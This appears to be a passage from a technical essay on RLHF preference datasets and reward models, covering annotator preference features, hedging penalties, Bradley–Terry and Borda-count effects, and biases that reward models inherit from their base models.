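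The Community Alignment feature "promotes traditional, cautious choices that respect authority" is close to the dimension that ordinary sampling covered worst. It is active in 20% of pairs and has a win-rate effect of +17 points, so the more traditional response wins about 58% of the time at equal length. None of the 23 named PRISM features resembles it, and the closest is about discussing religion neutrally. PRISM's annotators may have had the same preference, but there is no sign in the extracted features that their choices could have shown it.

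Movva and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how each sampled its responses, since annotators in both received the same instruction. This probably explains much of the difference, but the prompts differed too. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write the opening prompts for Community Alignment and told it to avoid politics, among other topics, whereas PRISM encouraged conversations about contentious subjects such as abortion. Prompts about abortion would probably produce more refusals than prompts about travel, whichever sampling method a developer used.

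Which set of responses is better depends on the purpose. Models from different developers have different policies on refusals and opinions, so sampling from many of them produces contrasts that a single model might never show. A developer who wants to know how people feel about refusals would therefore learn more from PRISM. Negatively correlated sampling from one model gives more contrast in values while keeping the style fairly consistent, but it can also add contrasts that have little to do with the request, as in the website pair.

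### Other ways to widen the choice

A developer could also select varied responses from a large pool instead of generating them. *CommunityBench* (2026) does this with Reddit comments. Its algorithm favours comments that are relevant to the request but unlike those it has already picked. It rejects any comment whose embedding similarity to another option is 0.8 or more. Each final set must also span several levels of popularity and emotional tone. If its embeddings behave like those Schaeffer and colleagues examined, the cutoff will discard some comments that express different ideas in similar language.

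All of these methods can miss a preference that no candidate reflects. In a smaller study before the main survey, Zhang and colleagues let about 200 people in each country describe the response they wanted if none of the options suited them. Participants also wrote their ideal responses to four other prompts. The two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions stood out in these answers, so the main survey concentrated on them. A developer who asked a sample of annotators to do the same before generating the candidates would have a list of contrasts to include.

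## Features that vary but that the labels ignore or punish for another reason

Even when responses differ on a feature, the labels may show no preference about it, or may reflect a preference about something else. Movva and colleagues list every named feature for all seven datasets, so we can count how many of these measurable features also predict the labels.

| Dataset | Named features | Features that predict the labels | Share | Significance threshold |
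|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | 94% | 0.0016 |
| Tulu 3 | 19 | 15 | 79% | 0.0026 |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | 63% | 0.0021 |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 | 57% | 0.0022 |
| Reddit | 25 | 12 | 48% | 0.0020 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 7 | 44% | 0.0031 |
| LMArena | 22 | 7 | 32% | 0.0023 |
| All seven | 160 | 98 | 61% | |

The shares depend on how many pairs each dataset has as well as on what people prefer, so they don't show that Community Alignment's annotators care about nearly everything and LMArena's users about very little. A win-rate effect has a standard error of roughly 1/√m, where m is the number of pairs in which the feature differs. At LMArena's threshold, an estimate has to be about three standard errors from zero. A five-point effect therefore passes only if the feature differs in about 3,700 pairs, and a one-point effect needs about 93,000. This is partly why even very small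 effects pass in Community Alignment, the largest dataset.

The Bonferroni correction also makes the test stricter for datasets with more named features. Some correction is sensible, because testing 22 irrelevant features at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average. But a developer who wants to know whether annotators care more about one feature than another should compare the estimated effects and their margins of error, not whether each feature passed the test.

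### What a missing effect can mean

If a feature's estimated win-rate effect is zero, annotators may be indifferent to it, they may have strong but opposite preferences that cancel out, or there may be too few informative pairs to detect an effect.

The number of informative pairs is the easiest to check. With 100 of them, the 95% margin is about ±20 points, so the average effect could still be large even if the estimate is zero. An estimate of zero from 10,000 pairs has a margin of ±2 points, which means the average effect is small.

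Telling indifference from disagreement requires knowing which annotator gave each label. Suppose 50 annotators each label 20 pairs in which the feature differs, and the response with the feature wins half the time overall. If every annotator is indifferent, the rate at which each one chooses the response with the feature will vary around 50% by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. If half the annotators choose that response 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time, the standard deviation will be about 31 points.

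Two labels per person can be enough to tell an indifferent group from a divided one. An indifferent annotator's two choices would agree about the feature 50% of the time, compared with 68% in the divided group. With 500 people, the standard error is about two points.

Annotator-specific slopes make the same comparison within a regression. In Community Alignment, they show that hardly anyone cares whether a response discusses food. The feature for minimalist, budget-friendly choices is harder to interpret. Its win-rate effect is zero, but Movva and colleagues publish slopes only for the five features that annotators disagree about most and the five they disagree about least. This feature is in neither group, so the standard deviation of its slopes must be between 0.08 and 0.21. If its mean slope is about zero, an annotator one standard deviation above the mean would choose the budget option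 between 55% and 64% of the time. An annotator at 55% is close to indifferent, but 64% is a real preference, and annotators one standard deviation below the mean would lean just as far the other way.

In PRISM, leaving out one side's arguments has no effect on the win rate. Annotators may not care, or some may want balance while others want the model to take a side. Movva and colleagues consider Community Alignment the only one of the seven datasets with enough labels per annotator to analyze such differences. Preferences can also cancel across prompts, as with conciseness in summaries and creative writing, so it is worth splitting the data by type of request before concluding that people are indifferent.

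Noisy labels can also hide an effect. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the responses in five open datasets with an independent reward model. In four of the datasets, including Tulu 3's preference data, the model's scores matched only 70–80% of the labels. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some choices were arbitrary or between nearly identical responses. If the reward model were right in every disagreement, and the wrong labels were spread evenly, a true effect of ten points would shrink to four to six points. The real loss is probably smaller, because reward models also make mistakes.

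### Sustainability in Community Alignment

A large effect can be as hard to interpret as a missing one. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability has a win-rate effect of −34 points, so responses that do this win about a third of comparisons at equal length. This doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators dislike environmental advice, though that is the obvious explanation.

Movva and colleagues doubt this, because 75% of the annotators identify as centre or left-leaning. They think sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, as in the website pair. In another pair they print, someone wants outfit ideas for a formal event. The preferred response suggests a classic black tuxedo, while the rejected one puts sustainability first and recommends renting or buying second-hand.

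In the third example, someone asks what is driving the growth of remote work. The preferred response says work-life balance and the rejected one says environmental concerns. The rejected response addresses the question, but an annotator could reasonably think it gives the wrong answer. "Irrelevant" therefore seems to cover both responses that change the subject and responses that answer badly.

The political argument is fairly weak by itself, because plenty of people in the centre or on the left may not want environmental advice from a chatbot. The differences by politics and country suggest that annotators' values play some part. People who care about the environment may be more willing to see the environment as relevant to building a website.

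The other features in the dataset give better evidence. Some of their names describe the absence of a theme, so the table below reverses the sign where necessary.

| What the response emphasizes | Win-rate effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Sustainability | −34 |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −25 |
| Community and social ties | −20 |
| Technological solutions | −19 |
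| Economics or finance | −14 |
| Luxury and exclusivity | −10 |
| Well-being and relaxation | −10 |
| Time management | +8 |
| Traditional, cautious choices | +17 |

No obvious political outlook would reject spirituality, technology, luxury and sustainability all together. A dislike of responses that impose a theme on a practical request would explain most of these results. It would also fit the effect of +36 for answering directly without turning the request into an ethical or philosophical question. But it doesn't explain why traditional choices do well, or why sustainability does worse than every other theme.

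### Whether the sampling prompt caused the confusion

The way Zhang and colleagues generated the responses probably contributed. They prompted the model for diverse values but not for four equally good answers. Building a website involves few obvious conflicts of values, so the model may have to bring them in from elsewhere. A response that emphasizes a value will then often answer the question less directly.

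This overlap could even hide a preference in the opposite direction. Suppose responses that mention sustainability win 55% of the time when the topic is relevant and 25% when it isn't. If it is irrelevant in 73% of pairs, these responses win 33% overall, which gives the observed effect of −34. The annotators would mildly like sustainability where it fits, but the pooled coefficient would show a strong dislike.

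We don't know how much of the effect comes from the prompt, because Movva and colleagues didn't compare responses to the same requests under another sampling method. The existing data could still help, because the first turn of each conversation also includes a default response. If annotators mainly dislike irrelevance, responses that bring up sustainability should lose more heavily to the default response than to the others, which may also bring in unrelated themes.

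Annotators also explained their choices in 44% of the annotations. A developer could use these explanations to count how many annotators rejected a sustainability response because it was off-topic and how many objected to the environmental advice itself. At least one annotator counted sustainability in a response's favour, praising a restaurant recommendation for being sustainable as well as for its locally sourced ingredients.

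A developer could get a clearer answer by creating new pairs, taking a response that answers the question well and adding a sentence about sustainability. The original and edited responses form a counterfactual pair, meaning that they differ as nearly as possible in only one feature. Sustainability should be relevant to some of the prompts, such as a question about insulating a house, and irrelevant to others. A third set of pairs would add an off-topic sentence about something neutral, such as the history of web hosting.

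| Sentence added | If annotators dislike irrelevance | If annotators dislike sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability, where relevant | No penalty, or a gain | Penalty |
| Sustainability, where irrelevant | Penalty | Penalty |
| Neutral topic, where irrelevant | Similar penalty | Little or no penalty |

If both explanations are partly true, the penalty will be largest in the second row. About 70 pairs per row would give an 80% chance of detecting a 34-point effect at the 5% significance level. Detecting a 10-point effect with the same probability would take about 800 pairs per row.

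The developer could also ask annotators whether the inferred preference is right. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 20 choices per person, either between responses to a moral dilemma or between films. After each choice, some participants saw three inferred preferences and could keep or remove each one. Using this feedback improved predictions of their other choices by 4.5 percentage points for moral dilemmas but not for films. The film participants still preferred the summaries of their tastes that used the feedback. People may therefore endorse a description of their preferences that doesn't predict their choices any better, so asking annotators is a useful addition to new pairs but not a replacement for them.

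Knowing the reason matters because a reward model could apply the penalty to requests where sustainability is important. Someone who asks how to insulate a house would then get worse advice because other people didn't want environmental tips about websites.

### Expressed uncertainty in HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF has a similar problem with uncertainty. Responses that express uncertainty or deflect, instead of answering directly and specifically, have a win-rate effect of −14 points. They win about 43% of comparisons at equal length, and the feature is active in 23% of pairs. Movva and colleagues worry that a model trained on these labels will learn to avoid uncertainty altogether, when the annotators may only have wanted the model to help where it could.

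The feature covers both uncertain answers, such as "I'm not certain, but I think it's Nouakchott", and replies that don't answer the question, such as "Why do you want to know?" Annotators might mind only the second kind. PRISM's annotators penalized responses that expressed uncertainty instead of answering (−10), but they also penalized responses that gave definitive opinions instead of expressing uncertainty or staying neutral (−8).

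Movva and colleagues also describe a consistent dislike of clarifying questions in HH-RLHF, but their results are more mixed. Direct advice beats clarifying questions by seven points on the win-rate measure, but asking for clarification instead of giving substantive information has an effect of +3, and asking when the question is unclear has an effect of zero.

Annotators could also penalize hedged answers because these are more often wrong. In tests of recent language models, *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. An annotator with no objection to hedging might compare one answer of each kind, always pick the correct one, and toss a coin if both are right or both are wrong. If the errors were independent, this annotator would pick the hedged answer only 38% of the time, a win-rate effect of −24. The example applies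 best to factual questions, many of which Movva and colleagues removed from HH-RLHF before their analysis.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four datasets used to train an open reward model, including HH-RLHF, for expressions of uncertainty and certainty. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, so a text containing one was chosen about 47% of the time, compared with about 48% for a text containing an expression of certainty. In pairwise comparisons, annotators preferred plain statements to statements containing either kind of expression by about 9%, and preferred certainty to uncertainty by 8%.

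The reward model showed a much stronger preference than the labels did. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of uncertainty −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a plain statement with the average score would beat an uncertain one 99.7% of the time. These short answers may be unlike most of the training data, but a reward model can evidently have an extreme preference even when the tendency in the labels is mild.

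Zhou and colleagues compared existing GPT and Llama 2 models from before and after RLHF. They found that the RLHF versions used more expressions of certainty than uncertainty, while the earlier versions did the opposite. Movva and colleagues cite this work as evidence that training on HH-RLHF makes models more overconfident. That claim goes a little further than the experiments support, because Zhou and colleagues didn't train a language model on HH-RLHF and measure the change.

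Later tests show that reward models penalize hedging even when the answer stays the same. *One Bias After Another* (2026) added an expression of uncertainty to the start of each answer. Every reward model tested scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged correct ones, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached high or low confidence scores to the same responses and found that all the reward models tested gave higher rewards to those with high confidence scores. These results rule out deflection as the only explanation for the penalty, but they don't show whether it comes from HH-RLHF or what that dataset's annotators wanted.

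A penalty on hedging may not encourage precise answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models favour vague statements more than people do, so a language model could learn to avoid expressing doubt while still saying very little. Correcting for length might worsen this problem, since *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues, without testing it directly, that a length penalty removes hedges.

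Users tend to take the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the beginnings of answers to difficult trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. People relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty, but relied on answers that expressed uncertainty only about 10% of the time. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75.3% of the models' wrong answers had no hedge, so users would have had little warning of the errors.

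To measure annotators' preference for or against hedging itself, a developer would need pairs of responses that give the same answer with and without a hedge, including both correct and wrong answers. *One Bias After Another* proposes that a reward model should rank a direct correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a direct wrong one. Annotators can only give that ranking if they know which answers are correct. Otherwise they may well prefer the direct version whether it is right or wrong, and the labels will teach the reward model the same preference.

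## Why a change of responses changes the preferences expressed

Even if annotators never change their minds, changing the responses they compare can change the preferences a reward model learns. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a list (a), well-written prose (b), and the same prose with spelling mistakes (c). Suppose also that 55% of annotators rank a over b over c, while the other 45% like prose so much that they rank b over c over a. Everyone always chooses according to their ranking.

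If the developer compares only the list (a) and the well-written prose (b), the list wins 55% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model gives it a score 0.20 higher than the prose. If the developer instead compares all three pairs equally often, the list still wins 55% of its comparisons with either kind of prose. The well-written prose wins 45% of its comparisons with the list and 100% of those with the misspelt version, an average of 72.5%. The misspelt prose averages 22.5%. The Bradley–Terry model now ranks the well-written prose first.

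| Comparison | Annotators who choose the first response | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 55% | 37% |
| b against c | 100% | 82% |
| a against c | 55% | 73% |

The model can't match all three rates with one score per response. If b nearly always beats c, and a usually beats b, the scores imply that a nearly always beats c, but a wins only 55% of those comparisons. The best-fitting scores put b above a, so a language model trained on them would write prose even though most annotators prefer a list.

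Testing features one at a time, as Movva and colleagues do, would miss this change, because lists win 55% of the pairs in which only one response is a list, whichever pairs the developer includes. But in a regression with separate weights for prose and for spelling mistakes, adding c changes the weight on prose from −0.20 to +0.53. A table of win rates can therefore show a preference for lists while a reward model trained on the same labels favours prose.

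### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this result. They study hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. In the example, the hidden context is which group an annotator belongs to. They show that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate against all the responses, which they call the Borda count after a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way. (They include each response's comparison with itself, which changes the percentages above but not the order.)

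Their proof assumes unlimited labels, evenly sampled pairs, a small penalty on large scores, and a model that can give any response any score. Real datasets rarely sample pairs evenly, but *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for uneven sampling. If the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, the fitted model correctly predicts how often each response beats a random draw from that distribution. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank responses by this win rate.

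This means that if a and b are equally common, their average win rates are equal when c makes up exactly 10% of the responses. Below 10% the list ranks first, and above 10% the prose does. A change in sampling temperature, or in which language models write the responses, could easily move c's share across 10%.

Ranking b first isn't obviously a mistake. The list beats every other response head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count's tendency to pass over such a response as a known failure. But 45% of annotators put the list last, while none put b, the well-written prose, last. If the annotators who prefer the prose feel much more strongly than those who prefer the list, b may satisfy people more on average.

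Comparisons can't show how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most users of a college admissions chatbot have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to penalise that information, even though it matters a great deal to the students who need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking of responses by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

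The Borda count instead uses the number of responses ranked between two others as a rough measure of how strongly a person prefers one to the other. Prose fans rank c between the good prose (b) and the good list (a), while list fans rank nothing between them, so the prose fans' preference counts for more. But this extra weight depends on the developer's choice to include c. If the developer also adds a misspelt list that everyone ranks just below the good list, the average win rate is 70% for the good list and 63% for the good prose, and the good list comes first again.

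When developers make rejected responses by spoiling good ones, spoiling more of one kind can make that kind look better. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, also advise caution about pairs in which one response is an edited version of the other. They show that Bradley–Terry scores can represent the preferences exactly if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses come from independent draws. Editing one response into the other breaks that independence, though it doesn't always make the scores wrong.

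### Near-duplicate responses

Near-duplicates can also change the mix of responses. Suppose the developer has five almost identical lists, five almost identical pieces of good prose and one misspelt piece, and compares every pair equally often. Annotators choose at random between near-duplicates. Each list wins 53.0% of its comparisons on average and each good piece of prose wins 52.5%, so the lists rank first. With one response of each kind, the good prose ranked first. The extra copies added no information about what people want, but they made comparisons with the misspelt prose less common.

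In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) require that a reward model's scores barely change when someone adds a response very similar to an existing one. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit, with a penalty on large scores, does not meet this requirement, and they propose a weighted version that does. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights.

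One example illustrates the weights with three points at corners of a square, one of which has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate beside that point raises the corner's total weight to 0.42, and the other two weights fall only slightly. An unweighted fit would have raised the corner's share from a third to a half.

Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but art had the highest after the researchers added near-duplicate answers. Under the weighted fit, the averages hardly changed. Procaccia and colleagues built this case to illustrate the problem, and they say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

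Their guarantee assumes that every annotator values similar responses similarly, with similarity measured by, for example, the distance between embeddings. Our example breaks this assumption. Correct and misspelt prose may have very similar embeddings, but every annotator prefers the correct version. The weighted fit would still treat the two as near-duplicates and give each a smaller weight.

### Conjoint experiments and reweighting

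Survey researchers face the same problem in conjoint experiments, where participants choose between two profiles, such as election candidates, with randomly varied attributes. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) describe an average effect for each attribute, which is how much changing it alters a profile's chance of being chosen, averaged over the other attributes. If experience helps candidates from one party more than those from another, its average effect depends on how many candidates from each party the researcher includes.

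A win-rate effect is also an average of this kind. In the earlier invented example about sustainability, the effect was +10 points where the topic was relevant and −50 where it wasn't. With relevant responses in 27% of pairs, the average was −34. Using the same prompts and annotators, a developer could raise that share to 90% by generating responses that brought up sustainability mostly where it was relevant. The average would then be +4, and the labels would express a preference for sustainability.

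De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) recommend weighting the profiles to match a target distribution, such as the attributes of real candidates. The developer could do the same without collecting new labels, by giving the relevant pairs 90% of the total weight. But the estimate would then depend mostly on the 27% of pairs that are relevant, so a thousand weighted pairs would give about as much precision as 330 unweighted ones.

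Reweighting is harder for preference datasets than for conjoint experiments. A survey researcher can combine attributes almost freely, but a language model writes each response as a whole, so some combinations may never appear in the data. Reweighting can't make up for these missing combinations. The developer also has to know which pairs are relevant, and the feature "emphasizes sustainability" doesn't record that.

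Choosing the target is difficult too. The weighted fit of Procaccia and colleagues approximates what the standard fit would give if the dataset covered every possible response evenly. That protects against accidental duplicates, but users never see an even spread of possible responses. A more natural target would be the responses of the language model being trained, but these change during training.

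In our example, a reward model that ranks b first might train a language model to write b 90% of the time and a and c 5% each. If the developer then collected new labels on the language model's responses, the average win rates would be 54.8% for a and 52.3% for b. A reward model fitted to the new labels would rank a first, even though the annotators' rankings had not changed.

### Preferences that reverse between datasets

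Movva and colleagues found that annotators in different datasets can appear to have opposite preferences about the same feature. The autoencoders learned separate features for each dataset, so the researchers wrote a common list of general ones. GPT-5-mini then judged which response had more of each feature in 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. The researchers estimated each feature's effect on win rate, controlling for length as before, and left out features that appeared in fewer than 5% of a dataset's pairs.

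| Feature | Raises the win rate in | Lowers the win rate in |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant joke instead of substantive advice | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal, expressive tone | LMArena | PRISM |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

Informal tone had the largest effect of any feature tested in PRISM. Not every preference reversed, however. In separate analyses of each dataset, annotators consistently favoured direct, relevant answers and structured formatting.

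Reddit's data and HH-RLHF differ in their prompts, responses and labels, so a difference in how jokes are rated may not mean that Reddit users enjoy jokes and HH-RLHF's annotators don't. People wrote Reddit's jokes as comments, while a language model from 2022 or earlier wrote HH-RLHF's. Reddit's labels are upvotes from passing readers, who may enjoy a joke that wouldn't help the person asking for advice.

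Differences in the responses alone could reverse the sign of the win-rate effect. Suppose everyone has the same taste, so that a good joke wins 60% of its comparisons with serious advice and a bad joke wins 35%. If 80% of Reddit's jokes are good and only 20% of HH-RLHF's are, jokes would win 55% of the time on Reddit and 40% in HH-RLHF, giving win-rate effects of +10 and −20.

To find out how much of a reversal comes from the responses, a developer could generate responses to the same prompts in two ways and have the same people label both sets. Giving the same pairs of responses to two groups of annotators would show how much comes from the people. Movva and colleagues' comparison does neither, so although it supports their conclusion that preferences depend on a dataset's context, it can't show which part of the context is responsible.

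They also warn that developers who mix datasets may be training on contradictory preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this in HH-RLHF, where annotators judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of responses to prompts designed to make a chatbot misbehave. A model trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for a model trained on both. The model trained on both doesn't receive the instruction that annotators followed for each pair, so its preference depends partly on how many pairs of each kind the developer includes.

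### When the choice of responses stops mattering

Pukdee and colleagues show why the mix of responses matters for some reward models and not others. Apart from a constant and a scaling factor, the Bradley–Terry loss is the average, over all compared pairs, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probability that one response wins and the model's prediction. This divergence is zero only when the two probabilities are equal. More common pairs count for more in the average.

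If some set of scores matches the preferences for every pair, those scores minimize the loss no matter how common each pair is. With enough labels, the developer would then learn the same preferences from any mix that included those pairs. If no scores match every pair, the mix determines which errors the model makes. Munos and colleagues prove that there is then always another mix of the same responses that would produce different scores.

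*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a test for whether exact scores exist. They exist only if the log-odds around every closed loop of comparisons add up to zero. If b beats c 95% of the time instead of always, the log-odds are 0.20 for a over b, 2.94 for b over c and −0.20 for c over a, which add up to 2.94. For the total to be zero, a would have to beat c about 96% of the time instead of 55%. To run this test, a developer needs labels on all three pairs from some sets of three responses.

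Disagreement between annotators is one reason the check can fail, but some kinds of disagreement can leave the ranking unchanged. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average value to annotators if individual departures from that average are independent between responses and follow the same distribution for each, and if that distribution meets a mild condition. How often each response appears then affects the gaps between scores but not their order. Our annotators' departures aren't independent, because those who value b unusually highly also value c unusually highly.

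Even when everyone agrees, the preference a model learns can change with the responses compared if the model omits something that affects everyone's choices. If everyone likes sustainability where it is relevant and dislikes it elsewhere, a model with a single sustainability weight would learn a preference that depends on the mix of pairs. Using separate weights for the two cases would prevent this.

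Even a perfectly specified model needs enough variation in the training pairs. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with connectivity, which is low when two reward models could score the responses of interest differently while making nearly the same predictions for the training pairs. For a reward that is linear in its features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix like Σ.

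Connectivity was tested by training reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and measuring their accuracy on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset relabelled with an existing reward model. The margin in the table is the size of the score gaps each model learned.

| Training data | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
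| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| Reddit (Stanford Human Preferences) | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

Reddit's high connectivity may explain why it did better than the two safety-related datasets despite its smaller margin. But there are only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. The datasets were also labeled in different ways, so comparing their accuracies doesn't isolate the effect of the responses.

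Where one score per response can't fit the labels, a developer could instead train a model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one annotators will prefer, as Munos and colleagues propose. In our example, it could learn that a beats b 55% of the time however common c is. Munos and colleagues then train a language model to do as well as possible against any rival, which here means always writing the list, even though 45% of annotators rank it last.

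*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead trains several reward models and weights them so that the weighted share of models preferring each response matches the share of annotators who prefer it. Two reward models, one for each ranking, weighted 55% and 45%, would match all three of our comparisons exactly. When a small set of reward models can't match every comparison, the method minimises the average squared error over pairs of responses from the original language model. Errors on common pairs then count for more, so the choice of responses can still affect the result.

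## How to tell what is driving a reward model

When a reward model scores lists above prose, the responses alone can't be the source of that preference. If the labels carry no information about a feature, training on the pairs doesn't teach the model to favor it.

The toy model with one weight per feature makes this easy to check. Suppose a feature has weight w, and the response with the feature wins a share p of the pairs in which only one response has it. If nothing else differs, the average slope of the loss over those pairs is

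σ(w) − p

Training moves the weight until this slope is zero, which is when σ(w) equals p. The table shows how training changes a weight that starts at 0.5 because the network was already biased towards the feature.

| Training pairs | Slope at the start | Weight after long training |
|---|---|---|
| The response with the feature wins 60% | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| The response with the feature wins 40% | 0.22 | −0.41 |
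| Annotators toss coins | 0.12 | 0 |
| The responses never differ on the feature | None | 0.5 |

Coin-toss labels remove a preference, apart from random error. Pairs that never differ on the feature leave the preference as it was. A reward model's liking for a feature can therefore come from three places:

- The labels favour the feature itself.
- The labels favour something that tends to occur with the feature.
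- The base model, meaning the language model from which the developer built the reward model, already leaned that way.

The responses still matter, since they determine which weights the labels can move and which features move together. A preference can also spread from a feature the labels favour to one the network represents similarly, even if the two never occur together in the pairs. Most real preferences probably reflect both the starting weights and the labels, because a single pass through the data may leave a weight partway between its starting point and the value the labels support.

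### Preferences that come from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models, some built from Meta's Llama models and the rest from Google's Gemma models. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They then looked at how each model ranked 263 words that psychologists had sorted into agency words, such as "success", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love", which concern relationships.

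Across 27 wordings of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words moderately higher and communion words moderately lower than the Gemma-based models did. Communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens for both families, but the Llama-based models averaged 2.3 agency words in the top ten, while the Gemma-based models had none.

A reward model might score "love" highly just because it is a common answer to anything. Christian and colleagues therefore also used 27 prompts about the worst thing ever, and the pattern reversed, as expected if the scores reflect values. They also found differences between the families on five moral categories, but for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the gap was in the same direction for the best and worst things. Those three results may reflect the words more than values.

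The difference was already there before any reward training. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign probabilities to agency and communion words that differ in the same way, both before and after instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues summarise the contrast between two language models with a score for each token,

½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p is the probability that Gemma gives the token and q is the probability that Llama gives it. The difference in logarithms is, up to a constant and a scale, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama through RLHF. Multiplying by the average probability stops tokens that neither model would ever produce from dominating the list. Of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion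 parameters.

They then trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same comparisons and settings. On 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed for about a third of the training, and then stayed the same. With another collection, the gap shrank as the number of comparisons rose from 13,000 to 106,000, and they conclude that it takes roughly 100,000 to mitigate the difference. Reward models built from Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

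More data may not be enough if the training method limits changes to the base model. Two reward models that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still showed a large gap, but their training method is designed to preserve the network's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, and training the whole network might remove more of the gap.

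Movva and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of the method, reasonably question how much one-word answers reveal about a model that mostly scores paragraphs. The best reply so far is that the earlier work found similar patterns in high-scoring answers of two and nine tokens, though these are still much shorter than a normal response. Still, it isn't surprising that the gap persists. Ordinary response pairs seldom differ mainly in whether they value freedom or love, so the labels probably provided few opportunities to change those weights.

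### Counting the pairs that differ

The easiest test is to count how many training pairs differ on the feature, which requires neither labels nor a reward model. Movva and colleagues report such counts for their features, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports them for 2,500 comparisons from Skywork.

If very few pairs in a dataset differ on a feature, that nearly rules out the labels as a direct source of the reward model's preference for it. For example, if 20 pairs differ on religious framing, the standard error of its weight is about 0.45, so the labels could shift the weight at random but couldn't reliably establish a preference of ordinary size. A strong, consistent preference for religious responses would then have to come from the base model or spill over from another feature.

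A high count shows only that the reward model could have learned the preference from the labels. The developer should also count how often other features change in the same pairs, because the labels can't be used to tell apart features that always change together.

The count has to cover everything the reward model trained on, which is often hard to do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examines four reward models trained on Skywork, but two of them appear to be models that Christian and colleagues describe as also trained on a mixture of 632,000 other comparisons. Checking only Skywork would miss most of those two models' training data.

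### Comparing the labels with the model's choices

The next test requires the labels and the finished reward model. The developer fits the length-controlled regression twice on the same pairs, once to the annotators' choices and once to the reward model's, and compares the feature's weight in each. This specific comparison is a proposal, though it combines published methods.

If the two weights are similar, the labels are enough to explain the model's preference. If the model's weight is much larger, or has the opposite sign, something else must have contributed. The pairs should be ones that the reward model didn't train on, because a network can memorise individual labels and would then match the annotators without having learned why they chose as they did.

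Comparing a reward model's choices directly with annotators' choices can make the model's preference look stronger than the one in its training labels. Suppose annotators pick the response with a list 60% of the time when nothing else differs, and a reward model learns this perfectly. It scores the response with the list 0.41 higher, so it ranks that response first every time. The comparison would show 60% for the annotators and 100% for the model.

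Other features reduce this effect but don't remove it. If the rest of the response adds a random amount to the score difference, with a standard deviation of 1, the model ranks the list first about 66% of the time, but the average probability it predicts for the list is about 58%. The second regression should therefore use the model's predicted probabilities, σ(sA − sB), instead of its choices.

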